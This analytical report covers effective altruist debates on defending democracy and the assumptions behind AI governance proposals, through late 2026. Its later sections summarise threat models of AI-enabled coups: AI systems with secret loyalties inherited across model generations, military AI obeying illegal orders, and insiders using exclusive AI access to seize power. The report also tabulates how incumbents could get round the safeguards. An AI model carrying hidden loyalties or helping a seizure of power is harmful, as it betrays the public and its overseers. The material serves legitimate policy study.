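Focus for Democracy, an American evaluator, has a much more exact standard. Its *Our Approach* compares programmes by how many votes they produce in key competitive races for a given sum. *Our Cost Effectiveness Approach* explains that the estimates rest wherever possible on randomised trials, in which a campaign contacts some voters chosen at random and compares them with the rest. Such trials are far stronger evidence than expert opinion, but they measure only votes, so a donor still has to decide which party's votes protect democracy, and by how much.

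Both methods can miss a case like Hungary. Power for Democracies in effect paused its work there when a proposed law threatened to cut off foreign money for civil society. Outside donors had good reason to think the country was closed to them, but it became the clearest recent success when Hungarians voted out Viktor Orbán in April 2026.

### What the largest funder does

Brennan notes that more than half of effective altruist funding comes from Coefficient Giving, so it largely decides whether the movement has a programme in this area. It has done little on the subject. In 2017, as Open Philanthropy, it gave about $600,000 to the Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting, a system in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. It later made a larger grant. Its 2022 competition for new causes produced the essay on American destabilization and another on guarding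 against authoritarian lock-in. When it took its present name in November 2025, none of the funds it listed was for defending democracy, and Moskovitz has made his gifts to political campaigns personally.

The money for approval voting helped Fargo, North Dakota, adopt the system in 2018, with nearly 64% of the vote. But polarising politicians have a reason to repeal a reform that makes it harder for them to win, and in 2025 the state legislature banned approval voting. The bill's sponsor complained that the system favoured middle-of-the-road candidates over people with firm principles.

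### The case for making democracy a priority

In 2025 Yelnats, who wrote the destabilization essay, described the causes of American decline as a sequence. First, campaign money, partisan primaries and the voting system help a demagogue capture a party. The demagogue then wins an election, and the new government begins to ignore the courts. Yelnats wanted effective altruists to work on the first and last stages, because the last is urgent and the first gets little attention while people are busy with the last.

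Late that year another forum post estimated that efforts to reform American voting systems receive only $5 million to $10 million a year. Its author proposed spending $125 million in one year on a campaign for approval voting and open primaries, starting before the 2026 midterms. The author gave the campaign a 20% chance of averting authoritarian control and so protecting $400 billion of charitable work, which would be an expected $640 protected per dollar spent.

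The calculation assumes that authoritarian control would destroy all $400 billion, and that nothing else would prevent it. Democrats then won both chambers with the existing rules still in place in nearly every state. If a donor had paid for the campaign, its supporters could easily have credited it with a result that would have happened anyway.

A second argument is that democracy protects everything else that effective altruists work on. *How To Safeguard Democracy* points out that the movement needs freedom of speech and association. The most concrete example is foreign aid, which Brennan estimates saved 3.3 million lives a year. Brennan also reports that the government has since restored much, but not all, of the funding it cut. But elected presidents can also cut aid lawfully, so defending democracy would have only partly protected those programmes.

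Yelnats also considers democracy more urgent than global health or animal welfare, because a failed democracy may never recover. Most recent democratic declines have ended in recovery, so the argument is strongest for people who expect advanced AI to help future autocrats stay in power.

### The case against

The most common objection is that half the country is already working on the problem. *How To Safeguard Democracy* accepts that countless groups defend democracy, but argues that few of them use political science to choose what to do. Effective altruists could supply the research and leave the funding to others. This would cost little, but it would help only if researchers could tell good projects from bad ones, and Sekar's account suggests they can do so only roughly.

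Other critics doubt that the movement has the right skills. In the 2025 debate, one commenter cited the failed 2023 attempt to remove Sam Altman as head of OpenAI, which involved board members close to effective altruism. The commenter thought the movement should find and support people who are good at politics. Others replied that effective altruists had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI and the British government's AI institute. But persuading officials on a technical subject takes different skills from winning votes, and Flynn's defeat suggests that the movement is weaker at winning votes.

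Effective altruists who take sides could also lose their influence over AI policy. Brennan advises anyone willing to accept a political appointment under Trump not to donate to his opponents, and probably to take the job. *Are US EAs prepared for democratic backsliding* describes the opposite danger, that people will drop work on vaccines or global health that might anger Republicans in order to keep their influence over AI. The movement is also divided. *The EA case for Trump 2024* urged readers to look past issues that the election would hardly affect and to give weight to population growth and existential risk. *Why isn’t anti-fascism a bigger topic at EAG events*, by a Toronto landscaper outside the movement, asks why people at its conferences engage so little with anti-fascism.

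The focus on the United States bothers some effective altruists too. In 2020 a forum commenter objected to the phrase "our democracy", since Americans are only about 4% of humanity, and asked how many posts anyone had seen about India or Brazil. The usual reply is that the United States has far more military and technological power. Brennan adds that the American navy keeps the world's shipping lanes open. This reply is persuasive for existential risk, but weaker for a donor who wants to protect as many people as possible from repression, because India has four times as many people and its democracy has already declined further. India is missing even from Power for Democracies' list, perhaps because its government tightly restricts foreign gifts to charities.

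### The animal-welfare objection

Alene raised a different worry in *Half the World Is Trying to Promote Democracy; Shouldn’t EAs Help Animals?* in 2026. She feared that if effective altruists turned to democracy, almost nobody would be left to help farmed animals, because very few people outside the movement worked for them. Protesters for democracy, meanwhile, filled the streets near her home, and her law school classmates were working on the issue too.

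A commenter called Kes replied that the movement could direct other people's money, as Giving Green had done with $56 million for climate work. Another, Matrice, argued that repressive autocracies would make every cause hopeless. Tobias Häberli answered that food, water and the internet are also preconditions for doing good, but that this does not make them priorities. Applying the three-part test, he judged that losing democracy would be very bad but was still fairly unlikely, that the cause was among the least neglected, and that after centuries of interest in making democracies stable there was little reason to expect easy gains. He acknowledged that progress might currently be easier in the United States.

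Evelyn, a German campaigner for both causes, reported that an activist in Uganda has to be careful about what to demand, whereas Germans can attack factory farming openly. Alene was not convinced, because Americans have excellent protection for free speech yet kill about 9.5 billion birds a year. She also noted that elected state legislatures keep banning undercover investigations of farms and unelected judges keep striking down the bans.

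Alene observes that animals suffer far more now than in the Middle Ages, when there was much less democracy. Wealth explains this better than democracy does, since China has enormous factory farms and no competitive national elections. This still supports her practical conclusion, because if wealth and demand for meat drive factory farming, saving a democracy will do little for farmed animals unless someone also campaigns for them.

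### The forecasts of early 2025

Soon after Trump's second inauguration, a forum user asked whether the movement should fund the defence of American democracy. One sceptic predicted that Trump would not seriously harass former officials, openly defy a court order, seek a third term, or interfere with free and fair elections. The sceptic also expected, with less confidence, that Trump would reduce the risk of nuclear or biological catastrophe.

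The prediction about former officials failed. In September 2025 Trump publicly pressed his attorney general to prosecute opponents, and within days a grand jury indicted James Comey, whom he had fired as FBI director in 2017. A judge dismissed the case in November because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful.

Whether the sceptic was right about the courts depends largely on what counts as "openly" defying them. Brennan writes that Trump has openly defied as many as one in three orders against him. The figure seems to come from a Washington Post analysis of July 2025, which found that the administration had been accused of defying or frustrating the court in 57 of the 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against it. In one case, a judge told officials to turn back planes carrying deported Venezuelans, but they let the planes continue to El Salvador and then argued that his spoken order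 did not bind them. The administration denies defying the courts and usually offers a legal excuse. The sceptic was right that it would not simply announce that rulings no longer counted, but wrong to expect it to comply normally.

The sceptic's predictions about elections were more accurate, though the administration did try to change how states ran the 2026 vote. Courts blocked the attempts and the opposition won. The prediction about a third term remains open until 2028. On war, Trump helped arrange a ceasefire in Gaza in October 2025, but he took the United States into a war with Iran that closed the Strait of Hormuz to much of the world's oil.

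The sceptic also argued for keeping the movement's money out because lawsuits against Trump were unlikely to lack funds or talent when so many lawyers opposed him. But large law firms handled a much smaller share of the challenges to his executive orders in 2025 than in his first term, and advocacy groups and state governments took on much of the work. A donor who assumed in February 2025 that the law firms would take these cases again would have missed a need that arose within months.

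## The assumption in AI governance that states are competent and steady

Effective altruists disagree about paying to defend democracy, but many of them work on rules for AI, most of which need a government to apply them. That government has to hire experts, inspect companies and keep roughly the same policy after an election. Critics say researchers took such governments for granted, although the early proposals show that researchers had considered several ways governments fail, especially capture by industry. But a government could undo much of what they proposed by changing its policy, and the United States revoked its first rules for frontier AI within fifteen months.

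### Four early proposals

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set out research questions for what was then a new field. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed national rules for the most capable models, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described international bodies that could support such rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) examined how governments could govern AI through the computing power it needs, which comes mostly from specialised chips.

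The third column of this table is an inference from the tasks in the second:

| Proposal | Tasks for governments | What the tasks require | Failures it discusses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe | Agree on safety standards, verify compliance, perhaps hand AI development to an international authority | Great powers that give up some control and keep their promises | Totalitarian capture, tyranny of the majority |
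| Anderljung and colleagues | Set standards, collect reports, inspect, fine, license | Expert staff, legal powers, frequent updates | Regulatory capture, lack of expertise, abuse of power |
| Ho and colleagues | Join international bodies, adopt their standards, perhaps admit inspectors | Steady membership and funding | Politicisation, refusal to join, secret cheating |
| Sastry and colleagues | Register chips, require reports on large training runs, stop dangerous ones | Technical staff, secure records, control of the chip supply | Leaks, loss of privacy, concentration of power, evasion |

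Licensing requires the most of a national government. Anderljung and colleagues suggest it only for models that could do large-scale harm. A company might need one licence to release such a model, as drug manufacturers do for a new medicine, and another to develop it, because thieves could steal it before release. Anderljung and colleagues compare the development licence to the rules for experimental aircraft, and to an American programme under which laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens must register, undergo security checks and admit inspectors. The regulator might also visit sites, name offenders publicly, fine them and bar them from the market.

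Companies can easily influence a regulator that understands less than they do. Anderljung and colleagues therefore recommend relying on independent experts, rotating officials between jobs, and making them wait before they join a company they regulated. They also warn that "corrupt or authoritarian regimes" could abuse the power to restrict AI, and ask what checks would prevent this.

So they did not assume a perfect state, but none of the four unintended consequences they list is repeal by a later government. They worried more that governments would act too early and that the rules would become difficult to change before anyone understood the technology.

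The international proposals depend on many governments at once. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries could reward members of a new AI organisation with access to computing resources, or refuse imports of AI from countries that it had not certified. They recognise that states might fear that others will cheat secretly, and note that negotiators failed to agree on how to verify the ban on biological weapons. A country can also join, comply openly for years and then leave after an election.

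Sastry and colleagues chose compute because data and algorithms are easy to copy, while advanced chips are physical and come from very few suppliers. Their twelve possible policies include an international chip registry and a system in which several parties must approve a risky training run. They disagreed about which of these policies, if any, would be desirable, and warned that design details could make a policy harmful. They define a policymaker as an "(ideally legitimate)" authority, which includes company executives as well as governments.

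In his August 2018 agenda, Dafoe asked what could persuade great powers to accept an inspection agency, and how to build a government that would not slide into totalitarianism. But he thought questions about domestic politics were generally less relevant if artificial general intelligence arrived within ten years. That now looks like a mistake. By January 2025, the White House had changed parties twice, and the second change reversed much of American AI policy.

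### Where the assumption came from

Researchers rarely state such an assumption outright, so any account of its origin is partly inference. They may have taken it from older regulators or from the friendly governments of 2023, or formed it while designing rules for an ideal regulator.

Several AI governance papers draw on how other fields are regulated. Anderljung and colleagues cite licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Ho and colleagues take models from civil aviation, nuclear inspection, efforts against money laundering, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Sastry and colleagues include an appendix comparing compute with uranium.

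These comparisons can make a new AI regulator look more dependable than it would be. The US Congress passed its first major law against unsafe and mislabelled drugs in 1906, but did not require companies to prove that a new drug worked until 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad. An AI regulator would start without the laws, staff and public support that other agencies built over decades.

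Older regulators also fail. American aviation officials let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In April 2023 the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had been too slow to act on problems at Silicon Valley Bank, which had collapsed the month before. Researchers did look at some failures. Dafoe, for example, wanted to learn from the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Researchers probably described mature agencies because of the models they borrowed, but this does not show that any of them thought agencies could not fail.

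Government interest in regulating AI plausibly influenced the 2023 papers. Britain was setting up a taskforce on advanced AI, American senators were holding hearings, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Ho and colleagues mention the taskforce. Anderljung and colleagues cite a Senate hearing and the draft AI Act, and call the United States and Britain possible "natural leaders" in regulation. Many of their co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose research was aimed partly at officials. They had good reason to write for governments that were open to their advice.

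President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a number Anderljung and colleagues had given as an example three months earlier. Their paper may have influenced the order, or both may have drawn on the same estimates. Dafoe's agenda, which already considered international inspection and control, was not a product of the mood of 2023, since it appeared during Donald Trump's first term.

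The best-documented explanation for Dafoe's agenda is that he was designing for an ideal, an approach he openly recommended. One of the agenda's three parts, "AI Ideal Governance", covers what people would build if they could cooperate well enough. He compared this part to drawing a master plan for a city, and the part on politics to studying the quarrels between developers, residents and businesses. In a set of slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) described good governance as usually effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive.

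An ideal can be useful even if no government meets it, because people need to know what they are trying to achieve. The danger is that someone gives a government the ideal plan without studying the politics. In 2018, Dafoe made politics one of the three parts of his agenda and called ideal governance the least developed part, so the field had not yet spent most of its effort on ideals.

Dafoe warned of totalitarian backsliding in the same agenda, and Haydn Belfield, a lead author on the compute paper, had written about Trump and authoritarianism in 2016. This counts against critics who also blame the field's inattention to democratic decline. Both still wrote plans that needed good governments, perhaps because they saw no other way to control such a powerful technology.

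### American policy since 2023

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, safety tests and protections against theft. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents some power over industry. Neither issuing nor revoking the order required a vote in Congress, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but had not finished it.

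Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation. An elected president who keeps such a promise is not showing incompetence or eroding democracy. But companies and foreign governments could no longer rely on the reports, whatever the reason for ending them.

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up to test advanced models, survived in a different form. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He told it to help industry, assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign rules. It would still test for dangers such as models' ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described how the centre's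 staff had found weaknesses in their systems.

The centre's testing shows that technical work can continue under a government that dislikes the language of safety. But the institute never had the resources a licensing agency would need. Congress provided up to $10 million for its first year, while the British taskforce started with £100 million. The US government's cuts to health and nuclear-security staff in 2025 also gave reason to doubt that it would protect specialists whose work it did not understand.

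Policy on chip exports was more erratic. In January 2025 Biden's outgoing administration issued rules limiting how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and Trump's administration withdrew them in May. It had stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China in April, then allowed sales again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December Trump said he would permit sales of the more powerful H200. There are reasonable arguments for selling chips to China, including keeping its companies dependent on American suppliers. But a system for monitoring AI through chips would be hard to run if the rules changed every few months.

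The United States also left some of the bodies that researchers had used as models. Ho and colleagues had based their proposed Commission on Frontier AI partly on the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, and in January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from both. They had also cited the Paris climate agreement as an example of states reporting on their own compliance. The United States left that agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026, each time because of a change of president.

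### The voluntary accord of September 2026

By mid-2026 the administration had partly returned to oversight. In June, apparently because of the cybersecurity risks of new models, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Companies could choose whether to take part, whereas Biden's order had required them to report their test results.

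On 29 September Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives from Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, as Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

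Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- technical controls on its models, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and attempts by AI systems to enter other computers;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the other three.

The outside auditor is the most useful part of the accord, because AI companies otherwise judge much of their own safety work. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a common testing method. Two companies could therefore pass very different tests, and outsiders might be unable to compare the results. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law.

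Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The accord includes some of what researchers had wanted. Anderljung and colleagues had recommended outside scrutiny and considered self-regulation an important first step, but they thought self-regulation would probably be insufficient for frontier models without government enforcement.

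The accord needs very little from the state, so a weak or distracted government could not do it much damage, and a future president would have almost nothing to revoke. But it depends on companies that compete with one another and can stop complying without penalty, since it gives the government nothing to enforce.

Some of the administration's other steps did little to increase its capacity. Trump's order, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government communications where the law allowed. According to Business Standard, officials had 60 days to propose a federal definition. On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The force could lead to a more capable system, but three years after Biden's order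 the federal government was again studying what to do.

### Europe, Britain and the American states

The European Union has been steadier. Its AI Act became law in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order their withdrawal, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A new American president who opposed European regulation of American technology companies did not stop any of this.

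The EU delayed other parts of the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028. Officials blamed late technical standards, which companies needed in order to comply. Many member states had also missed the deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. The law survived, but the people who had to apply it were not ready. No one yet knows how firmly the Commission will use its new powers over general-purpose models.

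The British institute survived a change of government. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on threats such as crime, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It continued to test models before release.

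The institute may have survived partly because it has no power to block a model and companies give it access voluntarily. Labour had promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by September 2026. Both parties' support for a testing institute is good evidence of continuity, but much weaker evidence that Britain could run a licensing system.

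In the United States, state governments have been the main source of continuity. California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 but signed a milder one in September 2025. Since January 2026, that law has required large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who reveal dangers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025 that takes effect in January 2027. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025 and, from 2026, barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

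Federal politicians have tried to stop such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal money from states whose laws he considered too burdensome. He argued that companies cannot easily follow fifty sets of rules, which is a reasonable concern. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so removing California's would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

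These cases suggest that the form of a rule matters about as much as the party in power. A president cancelled an executive order in a day, while laws passed by legislatures have so far been much harder to remove. But the laws that survived require less of governments than a licensing system would. California mainly requires companies to publish plans and report accidents, so its officials do not have to decide whether a model is safe.

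### Rules for a weak or hostile government

Rules spread across several jurisdictions depend less on any one government. Anderljung and colleagues suggest regulating the models that people in a jurisdiction can use, wherever the developer is based. Their aim was to stop companies from moving abroad to escape regulation, but the approach would also help if a developer's home government repealed its own rules. Companies that want European customers have a reason to follow European law, and may find it cheaper to build one compliant product for everyone. The approach would do little about a model that a company uses only internally or sells only to its own country's army.

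If a regulator ignores a dangerous model, journalists, investors, courts or another country's officials may still act on a published safety plan or an employee's warning. Outside auditors can also help, provided the company cannot replace one who finds problems. These measures make concealment harder, but someone still needs the authority to stop the model.

Sastry and colleagues consider a technical control that would allow a risky training run to begin only if several parties approved it. If those parties were in different countries, a reckless government could not approve a run alone. But any party might block a harmless run, and the countries would have to agree on the system before the reckless government came to power. Sastry and colleagues also caution that some compute policies still need fundamental research.

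Dafoe recommends making commitments early, while the stakes are relatively low. His example is wealth from AI, which people may be more willing to share before they know who will own it. Political parties could likewise agree on limits before they know which of them will be in office when the most powerful systems arrive. Agreement gets harder as AI becomes more valuable and each party sees more clearly what it would give up.

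Durable rules can become outdated in a field that changes this quickly. Anderljung and colleagues want technical experts to update requirements regularly, and Sastry and colleagues want governments to revisit which computing technologies they control. An expiry date would force a review, but it would also let a hostile legislature end the rules by doing nothing. A safer arrangement would keep the rules in force until a legislature voted to change them, and let an expert agency adjust the technical thresholds in the meantime. The agency would still need good staff, and a president might be able to dismiss them even without the power to abolish the agency.

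## The assumption in AI governance that states stay lawful and democratic

A government with the experts and steady policies it needs to govern AI may still use AI against its own citizens, and its competence would let it carry out repression that a weaker state could not. Some of the best-known plans for advanced AI assume that the leading democracy will stay lawful for as long as it leads. Most of these plans date from 2024 or earlier, before V-Dem recorded the steep fall in American democracy.

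### The argument for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies form an "entente" to stay ahead in AI. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. In a passage quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, he compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

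Amodei restated much of the case in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The argument has roughly four premises:

1. Powerful AI could let a government repress its own people permanently and conquer other countries.
2. AI can help to build better AI, so whoever leads may pull further ahead.
3. Only a country with comparable AI could defend itself.
4. Democracies are much less likely than autocracies to abuse such an advantage.

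Amodei concludes that democracies must get ahead in AI, partly by refusing to sell China advanced chips. He doubts that nuclear weapons would deter a country whose AI could find submarines or disable warning satellites. Even if several powers had equally good AI, each could oppress its own population.

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American interests. He argues that nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people, so every country would lose a race to build it. That objection would apply even if every democracy obeyed its own laws.

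Democratic decline threatens a different part of the argument, the premise that democracies will behave better. If the United States took the lead in AI and then became a competitive authoritarian regime, with real but unfair elections, its government could use tools built for defence to watch journalists and opposition parties. Such regimes often lose power because the opposition can still organise and win, but an incumbent with far better AI than anyone else might prevent that. Foreign pressure would also be weak, since members of an American-led coalition might depend on the United States for AI and defence.

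Amodei recognises part of this problem. He ranks democracies that are competitive in AI as the second most worrying group, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of other autocracies and AI companies. He also writes that safeguards against turning armies and spies on citizens are "already gradually eroding in some democracies". He proposes arming democracies with AI, which they should use for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies, and never for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda. But a government that has begun to turn autocratic is the least likely to respect these limits.

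### How a leader could use AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of how AI could enable a coup. It considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. It identifies three things that would make a coup easier: AI systems loyal to people in office, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

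AI systems loyal to people in office could replace soldiers who might refuse to join a coup. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few of them were in mature democracies, where soldiers generally stay loyal to the constitution. Davidson and colleagues imagine a government that rushes military robots into service during a crisis. The robots have been trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but not which to put first, so they might follow an illegal order from the head of state.

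An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve the public while working for one person. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is the person most likely to insert one, especially once AI systems have replaced the staff who might notice. One generation of systems could pass the loyalty on to the next, until a government bought a military system without knowing it contained one. The researchers say that inserting such a loyalty into a prominent AI system would have been very difficult in 2025.

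Exclusive access to new AI models could give a few people an advantage even if no army used AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. That delay would matter much more if AI automated AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after full automation, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years. A leader could demand access on national security grounds and keep it from everyone else.

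Heads of state are among the people most likely to attempt a coup using AI because they already have authority over the army and civil service. They also have ordinary reasons to want obedient AI systems, such as getting their policies carried out, so a leader might acquire the means for a coup before thinking of attempting one. In one scenario, a head of state brings all advanced AI development into a new agency and reserves the best systems for personal use. The ruling party uses AI to help it win elections, spy on the public and prosecute its opponents. The leader eventually declares an emergency and replaces the legislature.

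Most of that scenario is familiar backsliding, with fewer people needed to carry it out. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. AI could let them investigate every opponent's taxes while leaving their friends alone. It could also replace officials whose job is to restrain the government, such as members of an electoral commission. A capable state could do this sooner than a disorganised one.

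There is some evidence that AI already helps autocrats. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. But China already had an extensive police state, so the result is weak evidence of how much the same technology would help a president who still faces independent courts.

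Davidson and colleagues call the danger "alarmingly high" but make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power. Their argument is much stronger on what AI could make possible than on how often anyone would attempt it. Coups are also rare in mature democracies partly because of courts, parties and public expectations, which would not disappear as soon as machines replaced soldiers.

### Government projects and joint laboratories

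If a leader's exclusive access to AI is dangerous, it matters a great deal who runs the most advanced project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would and should take charge of it. A commission that advises Congress on China called later that year for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Aschenbrenner's case can be put like this:

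1. AI far more capable than people would decide which countries have military power.
2. Companies cannot protect it from foreign spies or keep safety standards high while racing one another.
3. No company executive should control such a weapon.
4. The US government has laws, courts and a military chain of command that can control it responsibly.
5. The government should therefore direct the project, even if companies continue to do much of the work.

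If the country became competitive authoritarian, the first three premises would still hold, but a president who had weakened Congress and the courts would face few of the restraints in the fourth. The project would give that president exclusive access to the best AI and a good excuse for secrecy.

A single project would be risky even under a law-abiding president. Davidson and colleagues point out that nobody outside it might understand its systems well enough to check them for secret loyalties. The government would also have only one supplier, so a single hidden flaw could affect every military system. In another of their scenarios, the project's director replaces the staff with AI and eventually uses the army's robots against the president. Davidson and colleagues would avoid a single project unless it were necessary to reduce other risks.

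In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a laboratory belonging to many countries that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They argue that member states would have no reason to race each other, and that joint control would stop any one of them from using the technology for conquest. The plan depends less on any single government behaving well, because the other members could object if one turned authoritarian.

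But their objections might not stop the host government from seizing the computers and staff. Amodei has a similar worry about autocracies that host large data centres for foreign companies. A host can also withdraw lawfully. The United States and Britain agreed in Quebec in 1943 to develop atomic weapons together, with Canada's help. In 1946 the US Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, and close cooperation did not resume until 1958. Both countries were democracies throughout. Splitting essential equipment between several countries would give each member more protection than a vote on a committee.

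### Remedies that an incumbent could get round

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers and governments to agree on rules before AI can help much with a coup. The rules would require AI systems to obey the law, keep government systems from serving a political party, and prevent any one person from controlling enough military AI to seize power. Outside experts would test whether the systems follow these rules. Developers would tell employees, auditors, officials and legislators from all the major parties what their best systems can do.

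These remedies are meant for democracies, and Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of them. Here is how an incumbent in a competitive authoritarian regime might get round some of them:

| Remedy | How the incumbent might respond |
|---|---|
| Train AI to obey the law | Change the law, as Orbán did with his two-thirds majority |
| Inform legislators from every major party | Classify the information, or use a loyal majority to block inquiries |
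| Let outsiders audit the systems | Appoint friendly auditors |
| Buy military AI from several developers | Replace a developer that refuses with a more willing one |
| Limit the government's use of AI by contract | Punish a company that insists on the limits |

The rule about obeying the law may be the easiest to overestimate. An elected leader who dismantles democracy step by step usually uses legal means, so an AI system that follows every statute would help the leader do it. Davidson and colleagues recognise that some dangerous acts are legal and would need separate rules. It is also unclear what an AI system should do when a president and a court disagree about what the law requires.

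Their best answer is that rules a legislature adopts early might prevent an easy opportunity to seize power from arising. A leader who already has the means to seize power may be hard to stop, but many leaders would never try without such an opportunity.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic tested whether a company can use a contract to limit how a government uses its AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the department would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. The department wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

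Anthropic accepted some military work. The Decoder reported that critics had already pointed to its Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps immigration officials track migrants. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, cites an Al Jazeera report that the American forces who captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 had used Claude.

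In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions, and Amodei refused. In March the government declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the Defense Department stop using Claude and forbid its contractors to use it in their work for the department. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but no court has assessed that figure.

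The company challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found one unlawful. She ruled that the government was retaliating against the company for its public criticism and could not point to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

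The majority in Washington did not accuse Anthropic of bad intentions. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared the company might change Claude to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon thought the contract allowed. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery. But the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered a contractor that was open about its restrictions.

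In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would let the government punish American companies for refusing its demands. The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question important enough for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

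The department's position is partly reasonable, because in a democracy elected leaders and the law normally decide what the army may do, and a private supplier that could switch off a weapon would have power that nobody voted to give it. The dispute does not show that the department planned to spy on Americans. The department could also have ended the contract and bought from someone else.

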